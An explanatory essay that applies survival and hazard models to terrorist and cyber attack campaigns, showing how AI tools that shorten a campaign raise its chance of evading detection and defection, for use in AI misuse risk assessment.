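# How the length of an attack campaign affects its chance of success: survival and hazard models of detection, defection and abandonment

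## Why a shorter campaign is more likely to succeed

An attack campaign is one attacker's whole effort towards one attack, from the first preparatory act until the attack is complete or the effort ends early. The attacker may be a single person, a group or a state. Many campaigns end early because police arrest the members, an informer gives them away, a security team notices the intrusion, or the people involved give up. These losses are called attrition, and a shorter campaign leaves less time for them to happen. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until some event, gives a way to calculate how much shortening a campaign raises its chance of success. The calculation helps anyone who must judge how much more dangerous an attacker becomes when a tool, such as an AI model, speeds up the work.

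Suppose a campaign needs twelve months to finish its work and has a 10% chance each month of ending early, from whatever cause. It has a 0.9 chance of surviving each month, so its chance of surviving all twelve is 0.9^12, or 28%. If the attacker can do the same work in six months at the same monthly risk, the chance rises to 0.9^6, or 53%. The chance of lasting to completion nearly doubles without any change in the skill of the attacker or the defenders.

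A campaign's chance of lasting several months is found by multiplying its monthly chances of getting through, because each month's risk applies only to campaigns that are still running. If 1,000 campaigns face a 10% monthly risk of ending, 100 end in the first month, 90 of the remaining 900 end in the second, and 81 end in the third. About 314 are still running when the twelfth month begins, 31 end during that month, and about 282 reach the end. Over six months, the risk of ending is 47%. Adding the monthly risks would give 60%, and over twelve months it would give an impossible 120%. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), an introduction for cancer researchers, uses the same calculation for patients in a lung cancer trial. A patient's chance of going 45 days without a relapse is the chance of going 36 days, multiplied by the chance that someone who has got that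 far goes nine days more.

The constant 10% is a simplification, but the multiplication holds for any monthly figures. In Clark and colleagues' examples, risk rises over time for leukaemia patients and falls for patients recovering from surgery. The risk to a real campaign could follow either pattern.

### From a monthly chance to a continuous rate

Few campaigns last a whole number of months, so it is easier to work with a rate that applies at every moment. A campaign with a 0.9 chance of getting through a thirty-day month has about a 0.35% chance of ending on any given day. Thirty of those daily chances add up to 10.5%, slightly more than 10%, because each day's risk applies only to campaigns that have survived until then. With shorter intervals, such as hours or minutes, the total settles at about 0.105, which is the invented campaign's monthly hazard rate.

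Three quantities describe the risk.

- The **hazard rate**, h, is the chance per unit of time that a campaign still running comes to an end, for short intervals. It is a rate and has a unit: 0.105 a month is the same hazard as 1.26 a year.
- The **cumulative hazard**, H, is the hazard rate added up over the campaign. With a constant rate and a duration T it is simply hT.
- The **survival probability**, S, is the chance that nothing ends the campaign before it is complete.

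One formula connects them, and IEEE's *Hazard Function* gives it in the form that engineers use:

S = e^(−H), which for a constant rate is e^(−hT)

For the twelve-month plan, H is 0.105 × 12 = 1.26, so S is e^(−1.26), or 28%. For the six-month plan, H is 0.63 and S is 53%. Both values of S match the earlier answers. H can also be calculated from S, since H = −ln(S). A monthly survival probability of 0.9 therefore gives a monthly hazard of −ln(0.9) = 0.105.

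Cumulative hazards are convenient because they can be added. Logarithms turn products into sums, so an assessor who thinks a campaign runs a cumulative hazard of 0.2 in its planning and 0.5 in its later stages can add the two and convert the total, 0.7, to a survival probability of about 50%. Clark and colleagues concede that H is awkward to interpret, and suggest reading it as the number of events expected for each individual if the event could happen repeatedly. On that reading, the twelve-month campaign would end 1.26 times on average if it could restart after each ending. This is why H can exceed 1, while S always stays between 0 and 1.

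### Lasting to the end and succeeding technically

A campaign that nobody stops can still fail. The weapon does not work, or the intruder never reaches the system that holds the data. The technical success probability, q, is the chance that a campaign left undisturbed would achieve its aim. An attacker needs both things, survival and technical success, and the overall probability of success is their product:

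P = q × S

If the invented attacker has a q of 30%, P is 8.5% over twelve months and 16% over six. To get the same improvement in a twelve-month campaign, the attacker would have to raise q to 56%, which for most difficult projects would be a very large increase in competence. Shortening the campaign from twelve months to six multiplies P by about 1.9 at any q, but the gain in percentage points is smaller when q is lower. For an attacker with a q of 1%, P rises from 0.28% to 0.53%, so the attacker will still almost certainly fail.

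The product of the average q and the average S is exact only if the campaigns that survive are technically no better or worse than those that end early, which may not be true. If careless people are both easier to catch and worse at the technical work, the survivors will be more able than the average attacker, and the product will be too low.

A second difficulty is that extra time can make an attack more likely to work. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists time horizon among six attributes of an attacker that AI evaluators should specify, and explains that a patient attacker can refine the work, accumulate knowledge, wait for favourable conditions and learn from failed attempts. An attacker who saves six months by skipping the tests raises S but lowers q, and may be worse off. The increase from 28% to 53% carries over to P in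 full only if the attacker does the same work equally well in less time, which is roughly what a good tool allows.

### Where the method comes from

Medical statisticians developed these methods, and the term "survival", for studying patients. Their records were incomplete because some patients outlived the study. In one of the data sets that Clark and colleagues use, 550 of 825 women with ovarian cancer had died by the end of the study, and nobody could know how long the others would live. Engineers apply the same mathematics to the lifetimes of components and call the hazard the failure rate, the term used in *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the American standards agency NIST. Researchers applied the methods to terrorism much later. Kaplan (2012), in *Estimating the Duration of Jihadi Terror Plots in the United States*, identified 35 plots, of which 28 ended in arrest and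 seven reached an attack or an attempt, and estimated a mean duration of 270 days. He found no earlier estimate in the open literature of how plot durations are distributed. His *Terror Queues* models use the mathematics of waiting lines, treating plots as customers and undercover agents as servers, to estimate how many plots remain undetected and how fast agents can interdict them. Computer security specialists measure exposure by dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends inside a system before detection. Zhang cites a worldwide median of 14 days for 2025, from the security firm Mandiant.

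### Why AI risk assessors need it

Uplift is the increase in an attacker's capability or speed that a tool such as an AI model provides. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) defines it as AI helping people do difficult research faster and with less expertise. These two effects change different terms of the formula. Help that makes up for missing expertise raises q, while help that only saves time leaves q unchanged but shortens the attacker's exposure. An expert who needed twelve months without AI and now needs six has to stay free, undetected and committed for only half as long, so the attack is more likely to succeed. An assessment that looks only at q would make this help seem harmless, because it leaves out the chance that the expert would have been caught or given up during the longer campaign.

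*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the probability of a successful attack with AI divided by the probability without it. Since P = q × S, efficacy uplift is the ratio of the two q values multiplied by the ratio of the two S values. If q stays the same but AI shortens the campaign from twelve months to six, with a 10% chance each month that the campaign ends early, the efficacy uplift is 1.9.

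Tests of answer quality would miss a tool that only saves an attacker time. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reviews two early tests of quality. OpenAI tested 100 participants and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild, statistically non-significant gain in accuracy compared with the internet. The research institute RAND found no significant difference in the viability of attack plans. A tool that halved the time and left the quality unchanged would produce the same results on accuracy and viability. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* recommends that evaluators report, among other things, how much a model changes an attacker's speed compared with what the attacker already has.

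*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) models an attacker's probability of success as a function of time spent working, with one curve for attackers who have an AI assistant and another for those who do not. In this model, the assistant affects risk only through time, and safeguards help by taking up the attacker's hours. If the model also included a hazard rate, every month of work would carry a risk of losing everything.

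*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) comes closer to separating q from S. Its model of attacks by lone individuals has one parameter for the share of people with the technical ability and another for the share who would still be caught or stopped. AI assistance raises the first but doesn't change the second, which is about two-thirds for biologists with laboratory doctorates and one-third for everyone else. This simplification is defensible if AI assistance doesn't change how long an attempt takes. But if the hazard is constant, halving the duration would reduce the two-thirds to about 43%.

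The AI developer Anthropic has had to decide how much weight to give time savings when it assesses the risks of its models. For the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report that accompanied the model in April 2026, Anthropic asked more than a dozen specialists to rate the model's help with catastrophic biological scenarios from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, a level whose description includes "saves expert meaningful time", and nobody gave a 4. Anthropic judged that the model fell short of its higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, and treated general productivity gains as separate from the risks that its policy addresses. It was uncertain, however, how far the model might accelerate attackers who already have the expertise. By September, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic was describing the higher threshold as the functional replacement of rare expert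 talent. An outside critique, *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, describes the assessment more broadly, as covering whether models can replace expert researchers or "meaningfully accelerate" them. The difference matters because leaving out acceleration is reasonable only if experts would face little risk of failure during the months they save.

Evaluators have begun to estimate the time saved. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card of a model that Anthropic released in November 2026. Participants had 16 hours to complete a demanding research exercise with the model, and graders estimated that reproducing their submissions without it would have taken 15 working days. The equivalent estimate for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. If 16 hours are two working days, participants with the newer model worked more than seven times as fast as they would have without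 it.

Speeding up one task sevenfold speeds up the whole campaign by much less. If the invented twelve-month campaign contained one such task, the attacker would save 13 working days, or about 0.6 of a month, and the survival probability would rise from 28% to 30%.

The level of risk matters as much as the time saved. At a 1% chance of ending each month, cutting a campaign from twelve months to six raises its chance of survival from 89% to 94%, so an assessor could ignore the change with little loss of accuracy. At 30% a month, the same cut raises it from 1.4% to 12%, more than eightfold, although most such campaigns would still fail. The effect of a shorter campaign depends on the hazard in the particular weeks or months that faster work removes.

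## Defining the campaign, its endings and the clock its risk runs on

A hazard of 0.1 a month could be the chance that police arrest one member of a cell, the chance that they break up the plot he belongs to, or the chance that the organisation behind it disbands. It may cover only arrests, or also plotters who lose interest. A monthly figure may be the wrong measure if the danger comes from buying materials and recruiting helpers and hardly grows while the attacker waits. An assessor has to settle these points before calculating anything, because a wrong choice can distort the answer by more than speeding up the campaign would change it.

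### Plot, person or organisation

Terrorism researchers use "plot" to mean a campaign aimed at a single attack, and the S in P = q × S is a plot's probability of survival. Much of the published survival analysis on terrorism, however, follows organisations. Gaibulloev and Sandler (2012), in *Determinants of the Demise of Terrorist Organizations*, studied 586 groups active at some time between 1970 and 2007. The average group lasted about ten years. About 26% did not outlive their first year, and 37% were still active when the period ended.

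Converting that ten-year average into a constant hazard gives roughly 0.1 a year. At that rate, a plot of 270 days, the mean length that Kaplan estimated, would have a 93% chance of reaching an attack or an attempt, but only seven of his 35 plots did. The group hazard is much too low for plots because an organisation can replace the people it loses. If a group starts three plots a year and police stop four out of five, it will have lost 24 plots after ten years but may still be recruiting.

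Groups can also end in ways that plots do not. Of the 371 endings in Gaibulloev and Sandler's data, 25 were victories and 106 were groups joining the political process, together more than a third. When Gaibulloev and Sandler left these groups out, the previous year's military spending, which had shown no significant effect, was associated with a higher risk of ending. Size may also have opposite effects on groups and plots. A group with 10% more members is 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points less likely to end in a given year, whereas extra members usually make a plot easier to discover.

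Other studies of groups define the end differently. In a 2010 study, Joseph Young and Laura Dugan treated a long pause in attacks as the end of a group, so they counted a group that resumed its attacks as a new one. Gaibulloev and Sandler object that groups such as the Basque organisation ETA suspended their attacks without disbanding, and they instead use the dates on which groups ceased to operate. The two pairs of researchers disagree about whether democracy helps groups last, and their different definitions may partly explain why.

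Some of this work omits the early months of a plot because it uses the Global Terrorism Database, maintained by START, a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland. Young and Dugan used this database, as did Blomberg, Gaibulloev and Sandler (2011) in *Terrorist group survival*. Under START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021), an event counts only if the attackers are "out the door" and on their way, so planning, reconnaissance and acquiring supplies do not qualify. The database therefore excludes plots that police break up during preparation, and those are the endings that an assessor most needs to count.

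Hazards for individual people also need converting into a hazard for the whole plot, unless the attacker is acting alone. Suppose four plotters each have an arrest hazard of 0.1 a year. If any one arrest exposes the whole plot, the plot's hazard is 0.4 a year and its chance of lasting a year is 67%. If any one of the four could finish the work alone, and no arrest led police to the others, the plot would be almost certain to last the year. Most real plots fall between these two cases.

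### When a campaign starts and when it ends

Kaplan dates a plot from the decision to attack. Court papers seldom give that date, so he works with an earliest and a latest possible date. START's *Terrorism and Targeted Violence (T2V) in the United States Data Codebook* (2025) includes a case only if there is evidence of a practical step, such as acquiring a weapon or researching a target, and excludes people who only made threats. If someone decides to attack in January, takes a first step in July and is arrested in December, the plot lasts eleven months by Kaplan's definition but five if it is dated from the first step.

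The clock can start at the decision to attack or at the first step, as long as the hazard and the duration are measured from the same point. If records that begin with the first step give a hazard of 0.2 a month, the chance of surviving five months is 37%. An assessor who applied that hazard to the eleven months since the decision would get 11%.

Endings are harder to define than beginnings. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), by Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson, covers 121 plots between 1993 and 2017 and uses four labels. A plot is "completed" if the perpetrators carried it through to the final stage, whatever the physical effect, and "successful" if they carried out the violence they had planned, however many people it harmed. It is "failed" if it broke down from within, through a mechanical mistake or a change of intention, and "foiled" if someone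 intervened, whether a relative, a member of the public or the authorities. The labels are independent, so one plot can have several. Leaving "completed" aside, the plots divide as follows.

| Outcome | Plots |
|---|---|
| Foiled only | 83 |
| Successful only | 15 |
| Successful and foiled | 7 |
| Failed and foiled | 7 |
| Failed only | 6 |
| Successful, failed and foiled | 2 |
| Successful and failed | 1 |

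Subtracting the other combinations from the 121 plots leaves 83 that were completely foiled, which agrees with START's figure of 82% for plots wholly or partly foiled. Seventeen plots have more than one label, so adding up every plot with some success (25), some failure (16) and some foiling (99) gives 140 outcomes for 121 plots. The success rate is 12% if only complete successes count and 21% if partial ones are included. *Jihadist Plots in the United States* (Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson, 2017), which covers an earlier count of 109 plots, lists 72% as completely foiled and 9% as partly foiled. The later data give 69% and 13%, so the combined share hardly changed while the share of partly foiled plots grew.

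A survival model needs exactly one ending for each campaign. START's 2025 codebook allows only one outcome per event, which can be foiled, failed or successful. But "failed" covers both plotters who change their minds, which is abandonment and lowers S, and plotters whose weapons do not work, which is technical failure and lowers q. An assessor who treated every failed plot as abandoned and then multiplied by q would count the weapon failures twice.

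Abandonment is also the most poorly dated ending in the records. Under the 2025 rules, coders enter the day of the attack for a successful or failed plot and the day of the first arrest for a foiled one. A plot that is quietly abandoned has neither date. In the simplest model in Kaplan's *Terror Queues* slides, a plot leaves the queue only through interdiction or a successful attack. His estimate of the number of plots in progress also excludes those that fizzle out.

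Even an arrest does not give a clear end date, since the authorities may have known about the plot for months. For the 114 plots with enough information, Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson compared the stage at which each plot was discovered with the last stage it reached. In 52 of them, the plotters got further after discovery. Of the 61 plots discovered when the plotters first communicated their intentions, only 13 stopped there, and 12 reached the final stage. In most of those 12, undercover officers supplied inert weapons and waited for the plotters to use them.

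A plot that depends on a weapon from an undercover officer can no longer succeed, however quickly the plotters work, so in the model it ends on the day the officer gained control. Using the date of the arrest instead would overstate how long the plot lasted and understate the hazard. If the police are only watching, a faster attacker might still strike before they move, so an assessor may prefer to model discovery and intervention as separate steps.

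### Several causes competing to end one campaign

Once each campaign has a single ending, each cause of ending can be given its own rate. Statisticians call these causes competing risks, because only the first to occur appears in the data. For example, detection may lead to an arrest before a member has had time to defect, and a group that gives up in March cannot be caught in June. Studies of terrorist organisations have also begun to separate causes. Gaibulloev and Sandler credit the political scientist David Carter with a first attempt, in 2012, to distinguish groups that fell apart from groups that an outside force defeated.

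The causes of a campaign's end need clear boundaries because informants can fall under more than one. Informants were the main means of stopping 29% of the foiled plots for which START gives a method. An informant the police sent in belongs under detection, and a member who changed sides belongs under defection.

Cause-specific rates add up. If h_j is the hazard from cause j, the total hazard h is the sum of all the h_j, and S is e^(−hT) as before. At any time t, a fraction e^(−ht) of campaigns is still running, and cause j removes campaigns from that fraction at the rate h_j. Adding up these losses over the whole duration T gives:

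share lost to cause j = (h_j / h) × (1 − S)

Suppose a two-year campaign faces a hazard of 0.5 a year from detection, 0.2 from defection and 0.3 from abandonment. The total is 1.0 a year, so H is 2 and 13.5% of such campaigns survive. The other 86.5% end in detection, defection or abandonment in the ratio 5 to 2 to 3. The right-hand column below shows the result if nobody were looking for the attackers and the other two hazards stayed the same.

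| Outcome after two years | All three causes | Without detection |
|---|---|---|
| Survives | 13.5% | 36.8% |
| Lost to detection | 43.2% | 0% |
| Lost to defection | 17.3% | 25.3% |
| Lost to abandonment | 25.9% | 37.9% |

Without detection, 37% of campaigns would survive, not the 57% obtained by adding the 43% that the police catch to the 13.5% that already survive. Of every 43 campaigns that the police would have caught, about 23 reach completion, defectors end 8, and the members abandon 12. Campaigns that escape one cause stay exposed to the others, so a measure against one cause always raises survival by less than that cause's share of the losses would suggest.

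The same arithmetic can make a cause look weaker than it is. In the example, police catch 43% of campaigns within two years. An assessor who treated the other 57% as survivors and applied H = −ln(S) would get a detection hazard of 0.28 a year, little more than half the true 0.5. This estimate is too low because many of the uncaught campaigns had already ended for other reasons, so police had less than two years to find them. A correct estimate divides the number of detections by the total time campaigns were running.

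The formula for the shares works only if the causes keep the same proportions throughout. If plotters mostly give up in the first months and police mostly find them near the end, the assessor has to split the timeline into periods and apply the formula in each one only to the campaigns still running when it starts.

The right-hand column also assumes that the causes are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Fear of arrest makes people quit and gives them a motive to inform on the others, so defection and abandonment might both fall if the police stopped looking. The error could also go the other way if disorganised groups are both the easiest to catch and the most likely to collapse, because the campaigns that detection ended would not have lasted long without it. Data on first endings cannot show whether the causes are independent, because nobody observes when a plot that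 the police broke up would have collapsed.

### Calendar time, risky events and people

Everything so far has assumed that risk accumulates with calendar time. To check this, an assessor can ask whether an idle month would add to the attacker's risk. Even in a month when nothing happens, a conspirator with a bad conscience can confess and members can lose interest. But if the only danger is that a supplier reports a suspicious purchase, the risk depends on the number of purchases, and waiting a month before the next one adds none.

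Most campaigns probably face both kinds of risk, and a simple formula covers them:

H = aT + bN

Here a is the hazard per unit of time, T the duration, N the number of risky events (a purchase, a recruitment, a message) and b the cumulative hazard that each event adds. A b of 0.1 means each event has about a 9.5% chance of ending the campaign. If some events are more dangerous than others, the assessor replaces bN with the sum of their separate values.

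Suppose that in the two-year campaign all the risk of detection comes from ten events at 0.1 each, while the risks of defection and abandonment still accumulate over time at a combined 0.5 a year. H is 0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, and S is 13.5% as before. If the attacker finishes in one year, the time-based part of H falls to 0.5 but the ten events still contribute 1.0, so H is 1.5 and S rises to 22%. If all the risk had depended on time, the same speed-up would have raised S to 37%. In the mixed case, S could reach 37% only if the campaign took no time.

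A campaign can require a minimum number of events. *A Causal Analysis of the Plots of Intelligent Adversaries* (Ramiah, Hastie and colleagues, 2025) models a plot as a sequence of preparatory phases that the adversary must pass through. If each phase involves at least one act that an outsider could notice, working faster does not remove those acts. A tool that makes some of them unnecessary would reduce the number of events. Cutting the ten events to five without saving any time would also lower H to 1.5, so it would help this attacker as much as halving the duration.

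Some evidence suggests that events matter. Klein, Gruenewald and Smith (2016), in *Opportunity, Group Structure, Temporal Patterns, and Successful Outcomes*, compared successful far-right attacks in the United States with failed and foiled ones, and found that the successful ones tended to involve fewer preparatory activities. This fits a model with a large bN, but also one with no bN, since plots with little preparation are probably shorter. To distinguish the two models, a researcher would need to compare plots of similar length with different numbers of events.

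The calculation so far assumes that b stays fixed when the campaign speeds up, but b may rise. Ten unusual purchases in one year may stand out more than ten spread over two, because whoever notices one is more likely to remember the last. In the example, halving the duration takes 0.5 off the calendar part of H. If crowding the events together raised b from 0.10 to 0.15, the event part would rise by 0.5 and cancel that reduction. With any larger increase in b, the faster campaign would be riskier. The strength of this effect depends on how observers keep track of events. It is weaker where reports stay on file for years, since a slow attacker's purchases then accumulate in the same place.

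Risk also grows with the number of people, because each member might talk and each recruitment adds risk. Suppose the example campaign has four members, each with a defection hazard of 0.05 a year, which gives the 0.2 used above. Needing only two members would halve the defection hazard, which lowers H by 0.2 over the same two years, and avoid two recruitments, which lowers it by another 0.2. H falls from 2.0 to 1.6 and S rises from 13.5% to 20%, nearly as much as from halving the duration.

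Adding people to finish the campaign sooner would slightly increase H in this example. If eight members could do in one year what four do in two, the abandonment part of H would halve, from 0.6 to 0.3. The defection part would stay at 0.4, because twice as many people would be exposed for half as long. Four more recruitments would raise the number of events from ten to fourteen and their contribution from 1.0 to 1.4. H would therefore rise from 2.0 to 2.1. An assessor needs to know how an attacker saves time as well as how much, because a tool that gets more work out of the same people would shorten the campaign without adding recruitments or exposing more people.

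Data on real plots suggest that other people are a source of risk. Two-thirds of START's 121 plots involved a single perpetrator, but only 14% were by true lone wolves, who acted without direct outside guidance and never met fellow conspirators or people they took for sympathisers. Of the plots by definite or possible lone wolves, 63% had some success, against 21% of all plots. Many of the other single perpetrators must have had contacts who were never members, so the number of contacts may be a better measure of exposure than the size of the team. Part of the difference in success may come from the choice of attack, since armed assaults were more common among the successful plots and bombings among the foiled ones, and lone attackers may have favoured armed assaults because they are simpler.

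PropertyCasualty360 (2010) reported that a terrorism model from the insurance modelling firm Risk Management Solutions makes interception twice as likely with three plotters as with one, and puts its probability as high as 95% with ten. These figures are outputs of a commercial model, so they reflect its builders' assumptions more than what happens to real plots. They roughly fit a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.3 per person, which gives interception probabilities of 26% for one plotter, 59% for three and 95% for ten. They fit equally well if most of the risk comes from contact between members. Three people form three pairs and ten form 45, so a hazard of 0.16 for the plot itself plus 0.063 for each pair gives 15%, 29% and 95%. A tool that lets one person do the work of three would lower H by 0.6 if the risk grows with each person, but by only about 0.2 if it comes mostly from contact between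 them.

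## Calculating what a shorter campaign gains

The gain is easiest to calculate for a campaign with a constant hazard rate h and a duration T that the attacker can plan exactly. Its probability of success is q × e^(−hT). If a tool lets the attacker do the same work k times as fast, the cumulative hazard falls from hT to hT/k and the probability of success rises to q × e^(−hT/k). This assumes that all the risk accumulates with time and none comes from single events such as purchases.

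An assessor can compare the two probabilities by dividing them or by subtracting one from the other:

ratio = e^(−hT/k) / e^(−hT) = exp(hT(1 − 1/k))

difference = q(e^(−hT/k) − e^(−hT))

Only the difference depends on q. The term 1 − 1/k is the share of the duration that the tool removes, so hT(1 − 1/k) is the cumulative hazard that the attacker avoids. The table shows the effect of halving the duration (k = 2). The values in its last column are for q = 100% and must be multiplied by q for any other attacker.

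| hT | Survival, full duration | Survival, half the duration | Ratio | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.1% | 97.5% | 1.03 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 60.7% | 77.9% | 1.28 | 17.2 |
| 1 | 36.8% | 60.7% | 1.65 | 23.9 |
| 2 | 13.5% | 36.8% | 2.72 | 23.3 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 8.2% | 12.2 | 7.5 |

Each figure in the third column is the square root of the one beside it. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, gives the same rule in reverse for AI agents working on software tasks. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work, doubling the length of the task squares its chance of success.

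Each successive halving of a campaign's length raises survival by less. At an hT of 1, the first halving raises survival from 37% to 61%, and the next two raise it to 78% and 88%, because each halving removes only half of the remaining hazard. Finishing instantly would raise survival to 100%, so the most an attacker could gain from speed is a 2.7-fold increase over the original 37%.

The formula also shows how much a defender would have to do to cancel the gain. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) models an intruder who has to get through n defences, each taking a time τ, while the defender detects intruders at a rate λ. The intruder's chance of staying undetected is e^(−λτn). With ten defences, five days for each and a detection rate of 0.02 a day, λτn is 1 and the chance is 37%. If the intruder needs two and a half days for each defence instead, the chance rises to 61%. The defender can bring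 it back to 37% by doubling either the detection rate or the number of defences, because the formula multiplies the three quantities together.

### Whether to use the ratio or the difference

The ratio grows without limit as hT increases. The difference rises and then falls, because at either pace nearly every campaign survives when hT is low and nearly every campaign ends early when hT is high.

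The peak lies where a small increase in hT would cost the slow and the fast campaign equal amounts of survival. The slow campaign loses survival at the rate e^(−hT) and the fast one at the rate e^(−hT/k)/k. Setting the two equal gives exp(hT(1 − 1/k)) = k, and therefore

hT = k ln k / (k − 1)

The left-hand side of the earlier equation is the ratio of the two survival chances, so the difference between them is largest when working k times as fast makes survival k times as likely. For k = 2, the peak is at hT = 1.39, where survival rises from 25% to 50%, a difference of 25 percentage points. For k = 4, it is at hT = 1.85, where survival rises from 16% to 63%. The peak is broad, and halving the duration adds at least 20 percentage points whenever the original chance of survival was between about 8% and 52%.

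A risk assessor usually needs the difference in success probability, because multiplying it by the number of campaigns gives the expected number of extra successful attacks. Suppose 20 campaigns start each year and q is 10%. Halving every campaign's duration raises the expected number of successful attacks per year by 0.05 if hT was 0.05, by 0.48 if hT was 1 and by 0.15 if hT was 5. The ratio is largest, at 12.2, for an hT of 5, but halving the duration there adds less than a third as many attacks as it does for an hT of 1.

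The ratio is more useful when the assessor starts from a record of successful attacks. If a type of attack has succeeded once a decade and hT is about 1, halving the duration raises the rate to about 1.65 a decade, and the assessor doesn't need to know q or the number of campaigns to calculate this. But a ratio quoted without the original probability can make a very unlikely attack seem urgent.

Both measures treat each campaign as a single attempt, so they understate the gain for an organisation that can start again. Wang and Lu (2026), in *On Completion Times under Memoryless Catastrophe*, study a task that restarts from the beginning after each random catastrophe. In the notation used here, their formula for the average completion time is (1 − S)/(hS). If a group's campaigns take twelve months and have a 10% chance of ending each month, it would need 24 months on average to complete one.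 With six-month campaigns it would need 8.4 months, so it would complete them 2.9 times as often, although each campaign is only 1.9 times as likely to survive. The rest of the gain comes from losing less time to campaigns that end early.

At an hT of 0.05, halving the duration barely changes a campaign's chance of surviving but still doubles the rate at which such a group completes campaigns. The model assumes that the group restarts at once with its hazard unchanged, which is optimistic for a group that has just lost members to arrest.

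### Working from the share of campaigns stopped

Sometimes an assessor has no estimate of the hazard rate or the duration, only of the share c of campaigns that end before completion. If the hazard is constant, c is enough. The original survival probability is 1 − c, which equals e^(−hT), and e^(−hT/k) is the same number raised to the power 1/k. So a speed-up of k has this effect:

survival rises from 1 − c to (1 − c)^(1/k)

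*Survival Analysis*, a set of lecture slides (Rodríguez, 2018), gives the general rule that multiplying a hazard by some factor raises the survival probability to the power of that factor. The formula is a case of this rule because, under a constant hazard, dividing the time by k has the same effect as dividing the hazard by k.

| Share stopped, c | Survival, full duration | Half the duration | A quarter of the duration | Gain from halving, in points |
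|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 95% | 97% | 5 |
| 33% | 67% | 82% | 90% | 15 |
| 67% | 33% | 57% | 76% | 24 |
| 95% | 5% | 22% | 47% | 17 |

The two middle rows match the shares stopped in Righetti's model of bioterrorism, which are 67% for biologists with laboratory doctorates and 33% for everyone else. Halving the duration would therefore increase the biologists' survival more. If the biologists also have the higher q, the gap between the two groups' gains in overall success is even larger.

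The value of c must include every kind of early ending to give the right answer. In the two-year example with three competing causes, counting only the 43% of campaigns that police caught would suggest that halving the duration raises survival from 57% to 75%, a ratio of 1.3. The correct figures are 13.5% and 37%, a ratio of 2.7.

When c is close to 100%, the ratio depends heavily on the exact value of c. For k = 2, the ratio is 4.5 when c is 95%, 7.1 at 98% and 10 at 99%. Telling these values of c apart would take a record of several hundred campaigns. The difference is less sensitive to c, falling from 17 percentage points to 12 and then to 9 over the same values.

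### Durations that vary

Few attackers know in advance how long their work will take. If the duration is uncertain, the chance of survival is the average of S over the possible durations, weighted by probability. Wang and Lu give this rule for any hazard that depends on the time since the campaign started.

With a constant hazard h, the average chance of survival is the Laplace transform of the campaign's duration. A campaign of length x survives with probability e^(−hx), so if durations have probability density f(x), the overall chance is the integral of f(x)e^(−hx) over all x. Prabhu and Hlynka (2021) prove this connection in *Laplace Transforms of Improper Random Variables* and trace the idea to a 1949 paper by the mathematician van Dantzig.

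The simplest spread to work with is the exponential distribution, in which a campaign still running has the same chance of finishing on any given day. If it finishes at a rate m, so that its mean duration is 1/m, the integral comes to

S = m/(m + h)

The probability that the campaign is completed before it ends early is then m/(m + h). A tool that speeds up the work by k replaces m with km, which multiplies survival by k(m + h)/(km + h). This factor is always less than k, because km + h is larger than m + h. Working twice as fast therefore less than doubles an attacker's chance of survival, however dangerous the campaign, whereas with a fixed duration the gain had no such limit.

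An exponential duration is an extreme assumption, since it makes finishing on the second day slightly more likely than finishing on any later one. Most projects consist of several pieces of work that each take time. Suppose there are n stages in a row, each with an exponential duration of mean T/n. The attacker survives one stage with probability 1/(1 + hT/n) and has to survive all n, so

S = (1 + hT/n)^(−n)

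Wang and Lu multiply in the same way for a task with n equal stages. The ratio now cannot exceed k for each stage, or k^n overall. As n grows, the total duration becomes more predictable and the formula approaches e^(−hT). The table shows the effect of halving the mean duration.

| Stages | Survival at hT = 1 | Ratio | Survival at hT = 5 | Ratio | Ceiling on ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% to 67% | 1.33 | 17% to 29% | 1.7 | 2 |
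| 3 | 42% to 63% | 1.49 | 5.3% to 16% | 3.1 | 8 |
| 10 | 39% to 61% | 1.59 | 1.7% to 11% | 6.2 | 1,024 |
| Fixed duration | 37% to 61% | 1.65 | 0.7% to 8.2% | 12.2 | none |

The spread of durations changes the ratio only modestly when hT is 1, but when hT is 5 the ratio could be anywhere from 1.7 to 12, depending on that spread.

Halving a campaign's length helps less when the length varies, because some campaigns happen to be short and were likely to survive anyway. Suppose the invented campaign, with its 10% chance of ending each month, needs two months half the time and 22 months the other half, so that the mean is still twelve. The short version survives with a probability of 81% and the long one with 10%, an average of 45%. Halving both durations raises these to 90% and 31%, an average of 61%. The average chance of survival rises by a factor of 1.34, compared with 1.88 for a campaign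 that always takes twelve months. Nearly nine in ten of the original survivors were short campaigns, whose risk was already low. The long ones became three times as likely to survive, but their original chance was only 10%.

With a constant hazard, any spread of durations lowers the ratio in this way, provided the tool shortens them all by the same factor. However, a spread can raise the gain in percentage points. At an hT of 5, halving the mean duration adds 12 points if the campaign has one exponential stage but only 7.5 if its duration is fixed, because the spread gives more campaigns a realistic chance of success. An assessor who is unsure about the spread should therefore be especially wary of quoting a large ratio.

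Biologists have studied the same problem in insects that carry disease. A biting midge infected with a virus can pass it on only if the midge outlives the virus's incubation period. Brand, Rock and Keeling (2016), in *The Interaction between Vector Life History and Short Vector Life*, calculate that 15.6% of midges survive long enough if the incubation period is fixed and 35.0% if it is exponentially distributed with the same mean. They also prove that, when the risk of death is constant, a fixed period gives the lowest survival of any distribution with that mean. They find that variation in the incubation period also weakens the effect of extra risk, so killing midges faster with insecticide can reduce the share that survive incubation by less than the fixed-period model predicts. The same would apply to a security service that raised the hazard rate for attackers.

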